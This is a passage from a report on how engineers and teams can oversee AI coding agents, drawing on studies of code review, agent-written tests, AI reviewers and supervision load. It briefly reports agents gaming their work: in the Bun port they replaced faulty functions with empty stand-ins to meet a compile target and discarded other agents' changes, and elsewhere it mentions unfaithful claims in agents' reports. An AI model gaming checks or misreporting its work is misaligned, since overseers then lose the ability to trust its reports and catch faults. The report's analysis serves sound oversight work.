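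In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the most relevant test with human participants, people refused far more unsafe requests when permission prompts included a few extra facts chosen for the decision, rather than a complete log. This suggests that which information an overseer sees matters more than how much, but the participants weren't reviewing code.

Designers have proposed several ways to select evidence for code. Wang and colleagues suggest visual previews and interactive summaries, which would especially help people who don't program. Yang and colleagues propose that a report give, for each claim, the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and what remains unchecked. For refunds, the agent might write: "The test shop refused a second refund of 60 on version 12. I have not tested two refunds at the same moment." The reviewer could confirm the first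 sentence by following a link to the record, and would know from the second which test to run next. Neither group has tested whether its proposal leads people to make better decisions.

Yang and colleagues tested a program that compares each claim with the log and flags the doubtful ones. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. The same AI model, given only a simple request, found 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. A reviewer who read only the claims the program flagged would still miss 13% of the unfaithful ones. The program could also encourage complacency, since it would usually be right.

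The review page for the refund change could first list any agreed tests that have no result, then actions outside the plan, then the flagged claims, with a link to the full log. It could also include a few unflagged claims chosen at random, so the reviewer has a chance to notice problems the program failed to flag.

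## Reviewing the finished code

Even a reviewer with good evidence has to decide how much of it to check. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a record of its work, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because agents produce more than people can examine in full.

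### When the four shortcuts work

One developer said he read the plan, objected to anything he disliked, and didn't care "what it does in between". Another worked from detailed specifications because checking every step was too slow. Relying on the plan is reasonable when the task is small and someone compares the list of changed files with the plan, which takes seconds. This approach fails if the agent departs from the plan in a way the list doesn't show, or if the plan itself is wrong. For example, if the plan for the refund feature says "reject any refund larger than the payment", the faulty function does what the plan says, and a reviewer who compares the two will find nothing wrong.

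Passing tests are better evidence, because they come from running the code. One developer argued that people could treat the code as "a complete black box" if a person took full responsibility for the tests and they captured everything the designer wanted. Few test suites meet that condition. Tests the engineer chose before the run come closest, while tests the agent chose may miss the same case that its code misses. A failing test is useful whoever chose it, because it gives the reviewer a place to start reading.

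Skimming can reveal missing or unnecessary code. One interviewee looked at the name and inputs of every new function before sharing his code, and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large pull request, though the diagram was still the agent's own description of its work. But a skim rarely reveals a fault in an ordinary-looking line, such as the one that compares a refund with the original payment.

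Agent-written code may look good enough that reviewers don't read it closely. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, 2026) found that agents often ignored existing code they could have reused, and so wrote more redundant code than human developers. Reviewers still tended to express more neutral or positive emotions about the agents' contributions. A comment's tone is only indirect evidence of how closely the reviewer read the code, but the tone of these comments suggests that the redundancy didn't bother reviewers much.

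The fourth shortcut is the hardest to avoid, because the engineer has little knowledge to rely on. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and said "they looked legit". Trusting the agent is reasonable if a mistake would be easy to undo, or if the engineer can judge the result without understanding the code. For example, someone who knows last month's sales can check a new sales report against them. Otherwise, the change needs a reviewer who knows the subject. One interviewee gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement is less reassuring if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

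### What people miss when the checks pass

The interviews don't show how many faults these shortcuts let through. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues measured how often people caught planted faults. Their 36 participants, aged 19 to 35 and mostly intermediate programmers, each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks, such as totalling a member's charges or building a waiting list. In each of two rounds of three tasks, the agent produced correct code for one task, a silent defect for another and a visible failure for the third, in which the automated checks failed and a comment described the problem.

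Participants' code had to pass these checks before they could hand it over, but they couldn't see what the checks tested. The researchers told them that the checks covered only basic functionality and that passing them did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

They resolved 28 of the 71 silent-defect cases with usable results (39%). Most had made some effort: in 65 cases, the participant did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. In 40 cases, they examined a risk related to the task's requirements, and in 35 they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26 of those. Participants resolved the other two defects without such a targeted check. The 43 unresolved cases break down as follows:

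| How far the participant got | Unresolved cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Examined a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 unresolved cases, the participant never looked for a particular fault. When participants produced revealing evidence, they resolved 26 of 35 cases. The main difficulty was therefore thinking of the right thing to test.

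Participants rarely realised they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they resolved the defect than when they didn't (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second). A manager therefore learns very little from hearing that a colleague is confident the code works.

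Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. However, the ratings were useful only for comparing one person's tasks with each other, because people who generally rated themselves as more thorough weren't necessarily so.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on fixing the defect, so this doesn't prove that slower reviews catch more defects. Participants also spent more of their time not typing when they resolved a defect (62%) than when they didn't (43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who judged reviewers by their activity could mistake that time for idleness.

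Participants who knew Python better resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so delegating work to agents doesn't seem to teach people how to check it.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came between the two, they resolved one of 11 (9%). The second group had only six people, too few for a firm conclusion. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

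Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They were no more likely to do an extra check, but their checks were more often relevant. This suggests that people can learn to check better, but because every participant saw the results, ordinary practice might also explain the improvement.

The 39% catch rate is not an estimate of what engineers catch at work. The researchers planted the defects in single functions, and the catch rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a different choice of defects would have changed the average. Professionals working on familiar code might do better, and one participant said he would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. But two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were faulty, and faults are usually rarer in real work, which probably makes them easier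 to miss.

### How to build a revealing test

The task with the highest catch rate asked for a program that totals a member's approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The silent defect was to treat refunds like cancellations and ignore them. In simplified form, the faulty code might look like this:

```
if entry.status == "approved":
    total += entry.amount
elif entry.status in ("refunded", "cancelled"):
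    pass
```

The word `pass` tells Python to do nothing, which is right for a cancelled charge but wrong for a refund. Suppose that the supplied tests consist of the first two rows below:

| Entries for one member | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A charge of 100 and a cancelled charge of 40 | 100 | 100 |
| A charge of 100 and a refund of 100 | 0 | 100 |

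Both supplied tests pass, and running them again would add nothing. The second is even relevant to the task, but it tests cancellations rather than refunds. Only the third row reveals the defect. A reviewer can find such a test in five steps:

1. Name one thing that could be wrong. Here, the code might ignore refunds.
2. Build the smallest input that would show it, which is a charge of 100 and a refund of 100 for the same member.
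3. Work out the correct result from the requirements, without looking at the code, and write it down. The member should owe 0.
4. Run the code on that input.
5. Compare the result with the prediction. The code returns 100, so it has ignored the refund.

The prediction is worth writing down even when the sum is this easy. In five of the experiment's cases, participants produced a result that revealed the defect but did not recognise what it meant. A total of 100 can look sensible to someone who hasn't already decided that it should be 0. The experiment did not test this procedure as a whole, so its value is inferred from where participants went wrong.

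The first step is the hardest. The six silent defects in the experiment suggest some questions that apply to many programs:

| Question | The revealing case | Defects resolved |
|---|---|---|
| What happens exactly at a limit? | One class ends at 10:00 and the next starts at 10:00 in the same room; they should remain separate | 1 of 12 |
| Can one person belong to two groups? | A member attends two classes and should appear on both lists | 3 of 12 |
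| Does the code use the latest record or just the first one it reads? | A machine's newest status comes after an older one in the file | 4 of 12 |
| Does the code use the earliest record or just the first one it reads? | A member's earlier request for a place comes later in the file | 5 of 11 |
| Do capital letters matter? | "HIIT" and "hiit" should count as one label | 6 of 12 |
| Can one entry cancel out another? | A refund equals the original charge | 9 of 12 |

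None of these questions requires programming knowledge. A manager or support staff member could ask whether someone can attend two classes and say what the list should show. One participant found a defect by noticing that the supplied example "did not test case-insensitive behavior" and then testing that behavior.

An engineer reviewing the online shop's refund function can ask what happens if the same action occurs twice, such as two refunds of 60 on a payment of 100. If the function allows the second refund, the engineer can give the agent the failing case and ask for a correction. The engineer should then rerun that case and all the earlier ones. As one of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees complained, every correction requires another review, because the agent may change other parts of the code at the same time.

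Such a test takes perhaps five minutes, which costs $7.50 at the $90 an hour assumed earlier. If 2% of changes contain a fault and each fault costs $5,000, the test saves money if it raises the share of faults found by more than 7.5 percentage points.

The procedure finds only faults that someone thinks to check for. Some faults also depend on timing or data that a reviewer can't easily recreate, such as two refunds issued at the same moment. Reading the code may be better for finding those, and at least one participant in the experiment found a defect that way.

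### Judging tests that an agent wrote

Several researchers have proposed that developers review an agent's tests instead of its code, because checking a short test would take less time. This works only if people can tell a good test from a bad one. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, to make that judgment.

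An assertion is a line of code that stops the program with an error if a stated condition is false. In the shop's code, an assertion could check that the total refunded never exceeds the payment. Each programmer saw ten short functions and judged whether an AI-generated assertion described each one correctly. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

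One function returned the items that two lists had in common, without repeats. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. The incorrect assertion checked for [1, 1], so correct code would fail it. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, whereas 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

An incorrect assertion in a test can do more harm than a missing test. Correct code fails the test, and the agent may then change the code until it passes. The reviewer would see a passing test even though the function returns the wrong answer.

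Programmers were no more accurate overall with a plain-English explanation than without one. When the explanation left out part of the condition, they were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with none. A reviewer should therefore not accept a test just because the agent's comment above it sounds right.

Programmers took an average of 97 seconds to accept an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds to reject one. Kaufman and colleagues also had ten other programmers think aloud as they judged five assertions each. When these programmers thought an assertion was wrong, they often worked through an example it would handle incorrectly, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. Reviewers would be safer looking for such an example before accepting any important test, even one that seems fine.

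Experience and knowledge of Python did not predict accuracy in this experiment, but Python skill helped Dissanayake and colleagues' participants. Even good programmers may find it hard to judge one line of logic by eye, and their skill might help more when they can run the code. The difference could also be due to chance, because the earlier experiment had very few beginners and advanced programmers.

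The assertions came from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and half of the ones the programmers saw were incorrect. If only five in 100 were incorrect, programmers with the same accuracy would wrongly reject about 25 correct assertions and catch two or three incorrect ones, so most of their objections would be mistaken.

A reviewer can avoid some of this difficulty by asking for concrete cases, like the refund tests the engineer wrote down before the run. These are easier to judge than a general condition written in code.

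### Asking an AI to review the code

The quickest extra check is to ask the agent whether its code is correct. Some participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study did this without saying what to examine, and these general checks seldom helped. A reviewer can also ask the same model in a new session, or ask a different model.

Most AI reviews of agents' code come from the same product that wrote it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 and found AI reviews on 8.8% of them. The product that wrote the code reviewed 208,145 pull requests, and a different AI product reviewed 45,269, with some overlap. The true numbers are probably higher because many reviews leave no detectable signature. The study did not count the faults that the reviews found.

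The best evidence on what AI reviewers catch comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). In a "lights-off" factory, AI writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision. The researchers collected 1,000 bugs that people had confirmed and fixed in public projects, and asked AI reviewers to examine the changes that had introduced them. Human reviewers had caught about half of these bugs before the merge, and the rest were found later.

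In Yang and colleagues' test, the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from about five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took ten minutes. In March 2026, *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) reported that eight leading models, when shown only the diff, found just 15% to 31% of the issues flagged by human reviewers. Models have improved since then, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because Yang and colleagues counted only confirmed bugs and let the models explore the whole project.

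Combined, the bugs caught by human reviewers and by Opus 5 come to 82.1% of the total. This figure depends on how the researchers chose the bugs. It includes every bug that people caught before the merge, plus the 64.2% of later bugs that the AI found, and counts people as catching none of the later ones. The calculation also assumes that people would catch the same bugs with the AI's review in front of them.

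AI-generated reviews may not save developers time or help them find more serious issues. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which these reviews redirected expert developers' attention. The developers found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. Yang and colleagues also cite Cihan and colleagues (2025), who studied 4,335 pull requests in industry. Developers there acted on many automated comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close on average. To keep the benefit of a second opinion, a reviewer could write down the likely faults before opening the AI's review.

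AI reviewers did worse on large changes, changes that mixed several kinds of files, and bugs that weren't visible in the diff. Their results also fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 tasks from one company's private code, where fewer than a quarter of the bugs were visible in the diff. A team that chooses an AI reviewer based on its public results could therefore find that it does worse on the team's own code.

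The six leading AI models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of their reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Only 8% of the reviewers' steps involved running code, and most of their work was reading and searching. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both said it worked. This is another example of the first of the four shortcuts, relying on a description of the code instead of checking its behaviour.

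There is only weak evidence that the second reviewer should be a different model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code and text. One review by the same model in a new session and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two same-model reviews. But the pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the best of the different models, so the advantage may have come from using a more capable reviewer. Song is also the sole author, and he excluded one set of reviews after auditing the data because he couldn't confirm where the text came from.

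*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) points the other way. Models in that comparison mostly found the same bugs, and combining two of them mainly added false alarms. In 19 of 150 samples, none of the five models found anything. Yang and colleagues also tried several ways of getting more from GPT-5.6 Sol, and mixing in other models did not stand out:

| Set-up | Bugs people had caught before the merge | Bugs that surfaced later | Cost per review |
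|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.50–$2.03 |
| One review, with a request for more comprehensive findings | 71.3% | 54.0% | $1.36–$1.81 |
| Three reviews by the same model, combined | 68.0% | 53.6% | $5.14–$7.48 |
| Three reviews by different models, combined | 66.8% | 52.8% | $5.57–$6.91 |

Improving the review request worked at least as well as adding two reviewers, at about a quarter of the cost. The improved request made little difference for Opus 5, which already reported more findings by default.

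Two AI reviewers may miss the same faults, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes contain a fault, and each reviewer finds 72% of them. One reviewer would miss about six faults. Two reviewers together would miss fewer than two if they missed faults independently, but still about six if they missed the same ones. The actual number is probably somewhere in between.

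An AI reviewer allowed to edit code can also make it worse. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 revise each other's solutions to programming problems. Claude repaired 26 of Codex's failed solutions and broke five that had worked. Codex repaired three of Claude's and broke 13. It is safer to have the reviewer only report problems and let the engineer decide what to change.

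Yang and colleagues conclude that AI review can replace human review only for narrow changes with minor consequences. Most of them work at Microsoft, which sells an AI coding agent, so they had no obvious commercial reason to be cautious. At the online shop, the engineer could rename a private function without human review if an AI has reviewed the change and the tests pass. For the refund function, the engineer could ask a capable model, in a new session, to list the faults it suspects, with an input and the correct result for each. The engineer would then check those results against the requirements and run the cases, plus any the model had not suggested.

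## How many agents one person or team can supervise

Building a test that can reveal an agent's mistakes takes a few minutes, and an engineer who runs several agents has less time for each. With enough agents, work comes in faster than anyone can check it.

### Parallel sessions and agents that direct agents

The simplest form of orchestration is to open several sessions side by side, each in its own copy of the repository so that the agents can't overwrite each other's files. The engineer still sees every plan and diff, but when an agent stops and needs attention, the engineer has to remember what it was doing.

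In more ambitious setups, a lead agent or a program directs the other agents, and the engineer no longer sees the instructions each one receives. If the lead agent tells one agent that a payment can have only one refund and lets another assume it can have several, the contradiction is in messages that no person has read. The final report also summarizes other agents' summaries, which may be wrong.

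### Porting Bun with 64 agents

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, had agents translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes about 50 workflows that ran over 11 days with one engineer in charge. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote or fixed some code, two others reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents were working at once, so each would have had less than a minute of Sumner's attention per hour if he had divided it equally.

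He therefore supervised the workflows more than the individual agents. Before any translation, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how to convert common patterns, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, he checked the workflows' output for problems and had Claude change the workflow when he found one.

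Agents sharing a folder ran commands that set aside or discarded unfinished changes, including other agents' work, a problem that a single agent would not have caused. Sumner banned those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled (that the computer could turn into a working program), agents replaced some faulty functions with empty stand-ins. A progress count could have hidden this, because the number of errors would have fallen just as it would after real repairs. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

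The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. At 300 lines an hour, an assumed speed for careful reading, one person would need about 3,360 hours, or 84 working weeks, to read them. Sumner relied mainly on these checks instead:

- Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million individual comparisons and did not depend on the language Bun was written in. He confirmed that they were running and that none had been skipped.
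- Two AI reviewers for each change, which saw the diff but not the writing agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong.
- His own reading. He checked whether the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two versions, and compared much of the code side by side.

By July, the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the translation introduced. One involved a line that looked almost the same in both languages. Rust drops that kind of line from the released version, so the work it did was lost there, though the version developers used for testing worked. In another, an agent left in a temporary size limit, which real projects then hit. The limit was labelled a stand-in in a comment, which a person reading the file might well have noticed.

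Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used. The 19 faults are only those that people had found within eight weeks of the merge. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one, so the port may well have been worth those faults. But the port was possible because a complete older version with thorough tests defined correct behaviour. Most work has no such version to check against, and the online shop, for example, has no older refund feature to compare with its new one.

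### The fan-out formula

Sumner could give each agent very little attention because other checks took its place. When a person has to look at each result, research on supervising robots offers a way to estimate how many agents that person can handle. Researchers call the number fan-out:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent can work alone, and interaction time (IT) is how long it then needs a person's attention. An agent that works alone for 12 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention takes up 4 of every 16 minutes, so one person has time for four agents.

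Fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once, has often been small. *Plan or not* (2014) reported a fan-out of 2.30 in a search-and-rescue task for a robot that could plan for itself and 1.66 for one that could not. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood found that the benefit of extra robots in a simulated search tailed off at about eight, and they suspected that this limit depended heavily on the task.

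By this formula, an easy way to supervise more agents is to pay less attention to each. If the engineer cuts IT from four minutes to one, the answer rises from 4 agents to 13. Suppose that 2% of results are faulty, that a four-minute check finds 40% of the faults, and that a one-minute check finds 10%. Over five hours of supervision:

| | 4 agents, 4-minute checks | 13 agents, 1-minute checks |
|---|---|---|
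| Results checked | 75 | 300 |
| Faulty results | 1.5 | 6 |
| Faults missed | 0.9 | 5.4 |

The engineer gets four times as many results but misses six times as many faults. If each missed fault costs $5,000, as in the earlier examples, the additional missed faults cost $22,500. The 225 extra results would have to be worth more than $100 each to outweigh that cost.

Better agents do not necessarily raise the fan-out. An agent that can work alone for two hours also tends to produce more code to check. If checking takes 40 minutes, the fan-out is (120 + 40) / 40, which is still 4.

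### Waiting and switching

The formula assumes that each agent needs attention just as the engineer becomes free. In practice, two agents may finish together while a third has stopped to ask a question. Later models of drone control added the time a vehicle spends waiting for its operator, including any time before the operator notices that it needs help. In an experiment with remote operators of automated vehicles at road works (*Introducing ROADS*, 2025), requests waited longer on average when operators had more of them to handle.

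A standard queueing model, often used for a mechanic who looks after several machines, gives an idea of the delay. Suppose that agents' runs average 12 minutes and the engineer's checks average 4, but both vary randomly:

| Agents | Results checked per hour | Average wait for each result | Engineer's time left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.1 | 1 minute | 53% |
| 4 | 11.9 | 4 minutes | 21% |
| 6 | 14.2 | 9 minutes | 5% |
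| 8 | 14.9 | 16 minutes | 1% |

Going from four agents to eight increases output by only a quarter, while the average wait quadruples. The engineer also loses nearly all the spare time for thinking about a suspicious result. A 16-minute wait may do no harm when the result is a finished diff, but it is too long when an agent is about to delete something and the engineer needs to stop it.

Switching between agents takes time too. If the engineer needs two minutes to remember what each agent was doing, IT rises from 4 minutes to 6 and the formula gives 3 agents instead of 4. Running related tasks together may shorten the switching time, because the engineer has less to recall.

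### A team's review hours

The same limit applies to a team. Suppose five engineers each have agents open six pull requests a day, and each pull request is 300 lines long. That makes 9,000 lines a day, which would take 30 hours to read carefully at 300 lines an hour. If each engineer sets aside two hours a day for review, the team has 10 hours, or 20 minutes for each pull request, which is enough to read only the first 100 lines carefully.

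A team that shares supervision may still divide the work badly. According to *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019), groups that control robots together can have unbalanced workloads and uneven awareness of what is going on. On a software team, the one engineer who knows the billing code may have to review every change to it while colleagues have time to spare.

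He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed what happened to review at a software company whose technology chief wanted twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. They analysed data on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The target dates from June 2025, and the company reached it ten months later, in April 2026:

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
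|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times the baseline, but AI tools may not explain the whole increase, because developers chose when to start using them. The researchers' preferred estimate, which adjusts for company-wide changes, is 1.46 times.

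The company's volume of pull requests tripled while its number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Almost all the extra reviews were approvals without comment, which don't show whether the reviewer read the code carefully.

Half of the company's pull requests in April 2026 had 61 lines or fewer, far below the 300 in the example, but a few large ones raised the average to nearly 290. Reading everything at 300 lines an hour would take about 42 hours per developer per month, up from 17 before the target.

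The company kept up by merging more changes without human review. Pull requests that people discussed did not merge faster. In 2026, the slowest tenth of them took at least 73 hours from start to merge, compared with 63 before volume rose.

Public projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed merged pull requests from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Among contributors it classes as "fleet operators", the share of pull requests with a formal human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% counting only repositories active throughout. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review on 61% of agents' pull requests in popular repositories, though maintainers may have read some without commenting.

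### What flat revert rates show

He and colleagues found no sign that less human review had damaged the product. The share of pull requests that were reverted, or undone by a later change, declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because changes that visibly broke the product would probably have led to more reverts.

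The evidence is much weaker for silent defects, because nobody reverts a change until someone notices the fault. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty and reviewers catch 40% of them, so 12 faults get through. If the catch rate falls to 20%, 16 get through. If one in six of the surviving faults leads to a quick revert, reverts rise from two to just under three per 1,000 changes, so it would be hard to tell from the revert rate that reviewers were catching half as many faults.

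Developers can also repair a fault without reverting the change. At the company, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times by April 2026, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or for bugs in new AI-written code. The total number of faults can also grow while the rate stays flat. If three times as many changes go in and the same share are faulty, customers encounter three times as many faults.

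Some damage may build up too slowly to show up in either measure. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that had not. The Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely problems rose by 30% and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%, and both increases lasted. Further analysis linked them to slower development later, plausibly because complicated code takes longer to change and review.

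Most of these projects adopted Cursor before April 2025, half had three contributors or fewer, and a warning doesn't always mean a fault. In the later company study, gains kept growing for nine months instead of fading. Both results can be right, because the company study measured pull requests rather than lines of code and followed paid engineers using newer models. The company's gains were small and uncertain in its older repositories, which suggests that agents may still struggle to speed up work on code with a long history.

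### Why checking is tiring

People review less well as they tire. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 60 people do three Python tasks to compare working without AI with three kinds of help from the same AI model: suggestions in the code, a chat window, and structured prompts. They measured "verification load", the effort people put into checking and repairing the AI's output, with an index that combined failed attempts, the time before the code first compiled, rewriting, pauses and switching.

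In one experiment, people using AI help reported less workload, finished sooner and produced more correct code. But stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and verification load partly explained the increase. The tasks were short and people did nearly all the work in one session, so the experiment doesn't show how tired someone is after a week of supervising agents.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased workload when people were only trying to understand code, regardless of the code's length or their experience. Participants had to follow the code while comparing the AI's output with their own understanding. This result may differ from Fan and colleagues' because of the task, since AI can take over much of the effort of writing code but reviewers aren't writing any. Supervising agents is mostly reading, so the less favourable result is probably more relevant.

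An engineer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said, "I have to work harder, I feel like, with AI", because being able to do more made doing more feel necessary. The programmer Steve Yegge recommends working with agents for no more than four or five hours a day, according to the technical publisher O'Reilly. This is one person's untested advice, but a manager who counts on eight hours of review a day from each engineer will probably get several hours of poor review, just as people approve prompts less carefully late in a session.

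### Fewer agents, smaller changes or less reading

The team with 30 hours of reading and 10 hours to do it in has four main remedies:

| Remedy | Human reading per day | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Run fewer agents, with 10 pull requests a day | 10 hours | Two-thirds of its output |
| Split the same work into smaller pull requests | 30 hours | Some time spent on splitting, and a view of how the pieces fit together |
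| Read three high-risk changes fully and skim the other 27 | 10 hours | Faults in changes that someone wrongly judged to be safe |
| Add tests and AI reviews | 30 hours, unless they replace some human reading | Faults that no test covers and the AI misses |

Running fewer agents is the only one of these options that gives people enough time to read everything. It makes sense for a team whose every change is dangerous, such as one that works only on payments. For other teams, the lost output is hard to justify, and managers may have set targets that encourage the opposite. Harvard Business Review's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026) reports that some companies reward employees for how much AI processing they use, which encourages them to run more agents whether or not anyone can check the results.

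Smaller pull requests are easier to understand, but splitting a 300-line pull request into three of 100 lines still leaves 300 lines to read. The team saves reading time only if the agent writes less code for the same result, for example by reusing existing functions. An engineer can ask for this in the plan and reject a diff that is longer than the task seems to need.

Reviewers can prevent more losses in the same 10 hours by spending more time on riskier changes. In the earlier example, a fault costs $45,500 in a billing change and $500 in any other. Suppose that three of the 30 changes are billing changes, 2% of all changes are faulty, and reviewers find 40% of faults when they spend an hour on a change, 15% in 20 minutes and 12% in 16 minutes. Spending 20 minutes on every change prevents about $450 in losses a day. Spending an hour on each billing change and about 16 minutes on each of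 the others prevents about $1,120.

Nearly all of that comes from the billing changes. Skimming the other 27 takes seven hours, which costs $630 at $90 an hour, and prevents only about $32 in losses. The team would do better to spend most of those hours on a second reader for the billing changes or on writing tests. It should still read a few of the minor changes, because otherwise it won't find out when the agents start making more mistakes.

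Automated checks are the cheapest remedy to expand. At the $3 per review mentioned earlier, AI reviews of all 30 pull requests would cost $90 a day, the same as one hour of an engineer's time. But Bun's two AI reviewers per change still let faults through, and its tests took years to accumulate. A team that wants to replace reading with tests also needs people who know the business to set the expected results. Writing tests is most worthwhile for code that agents will change many times, because the same tests run again on every change.

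He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also advise deciding in advance which pull requests can skip human review, and tracking the code that nobody reads any more. A team could also limit unfinished reviews, for example by starting no new agent run while more than five pull requests are waiting. The number of agents would then depend on how fast people can check the work.

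## Keeping up attention and skill

Even if a team starts only as many agent runs as it can check, its reviewers still need to stay alert and know what to look for. Their attention can lapse within hours, while their skill fades over months, or never forms if they learn the job using an agent.

An engineer who approves the shop's faulty refund function late in the afternoon because they are tired would probably question it the next morning. Flagging attention may also show in review times. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for complicated work that takes no longer to approve than simple work. Both signs are ambiguous, because people also get faster as they come to know the code.

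A reviewer who lacks skill does no better when rested. This person may read every line and comment on function names, but never ask what happens if two people refund the same payment. When a test fails, the reviewer can't explain why and hands the error back to the agent. Review times and comment counts would make such a person look diligent.

### What people learn when AI writes the code

The clearest evidence that AI help can stop a skill from forming comes from a randomized trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). In it, 52 programmers worked with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior engineers, but more than half had coded for at least seven years.

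Each person had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used, with questions that involved reading code and finding errors in it.

The group with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the group without it about 67%. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, closer to 15 percentage points.) The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, so the average person who worked without AI would have outscored roughly three-quarters of those who had it. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but this could easily be due to chance.

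The gap was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI running into more errors and having to resolve them. They had not planned to compare question types, so this result is more tentative than the overall gap. If it holds up, it is a problem for oversight, because a reviewer has to notice that code is wrong and work out why.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered at least as much as whether they had it:

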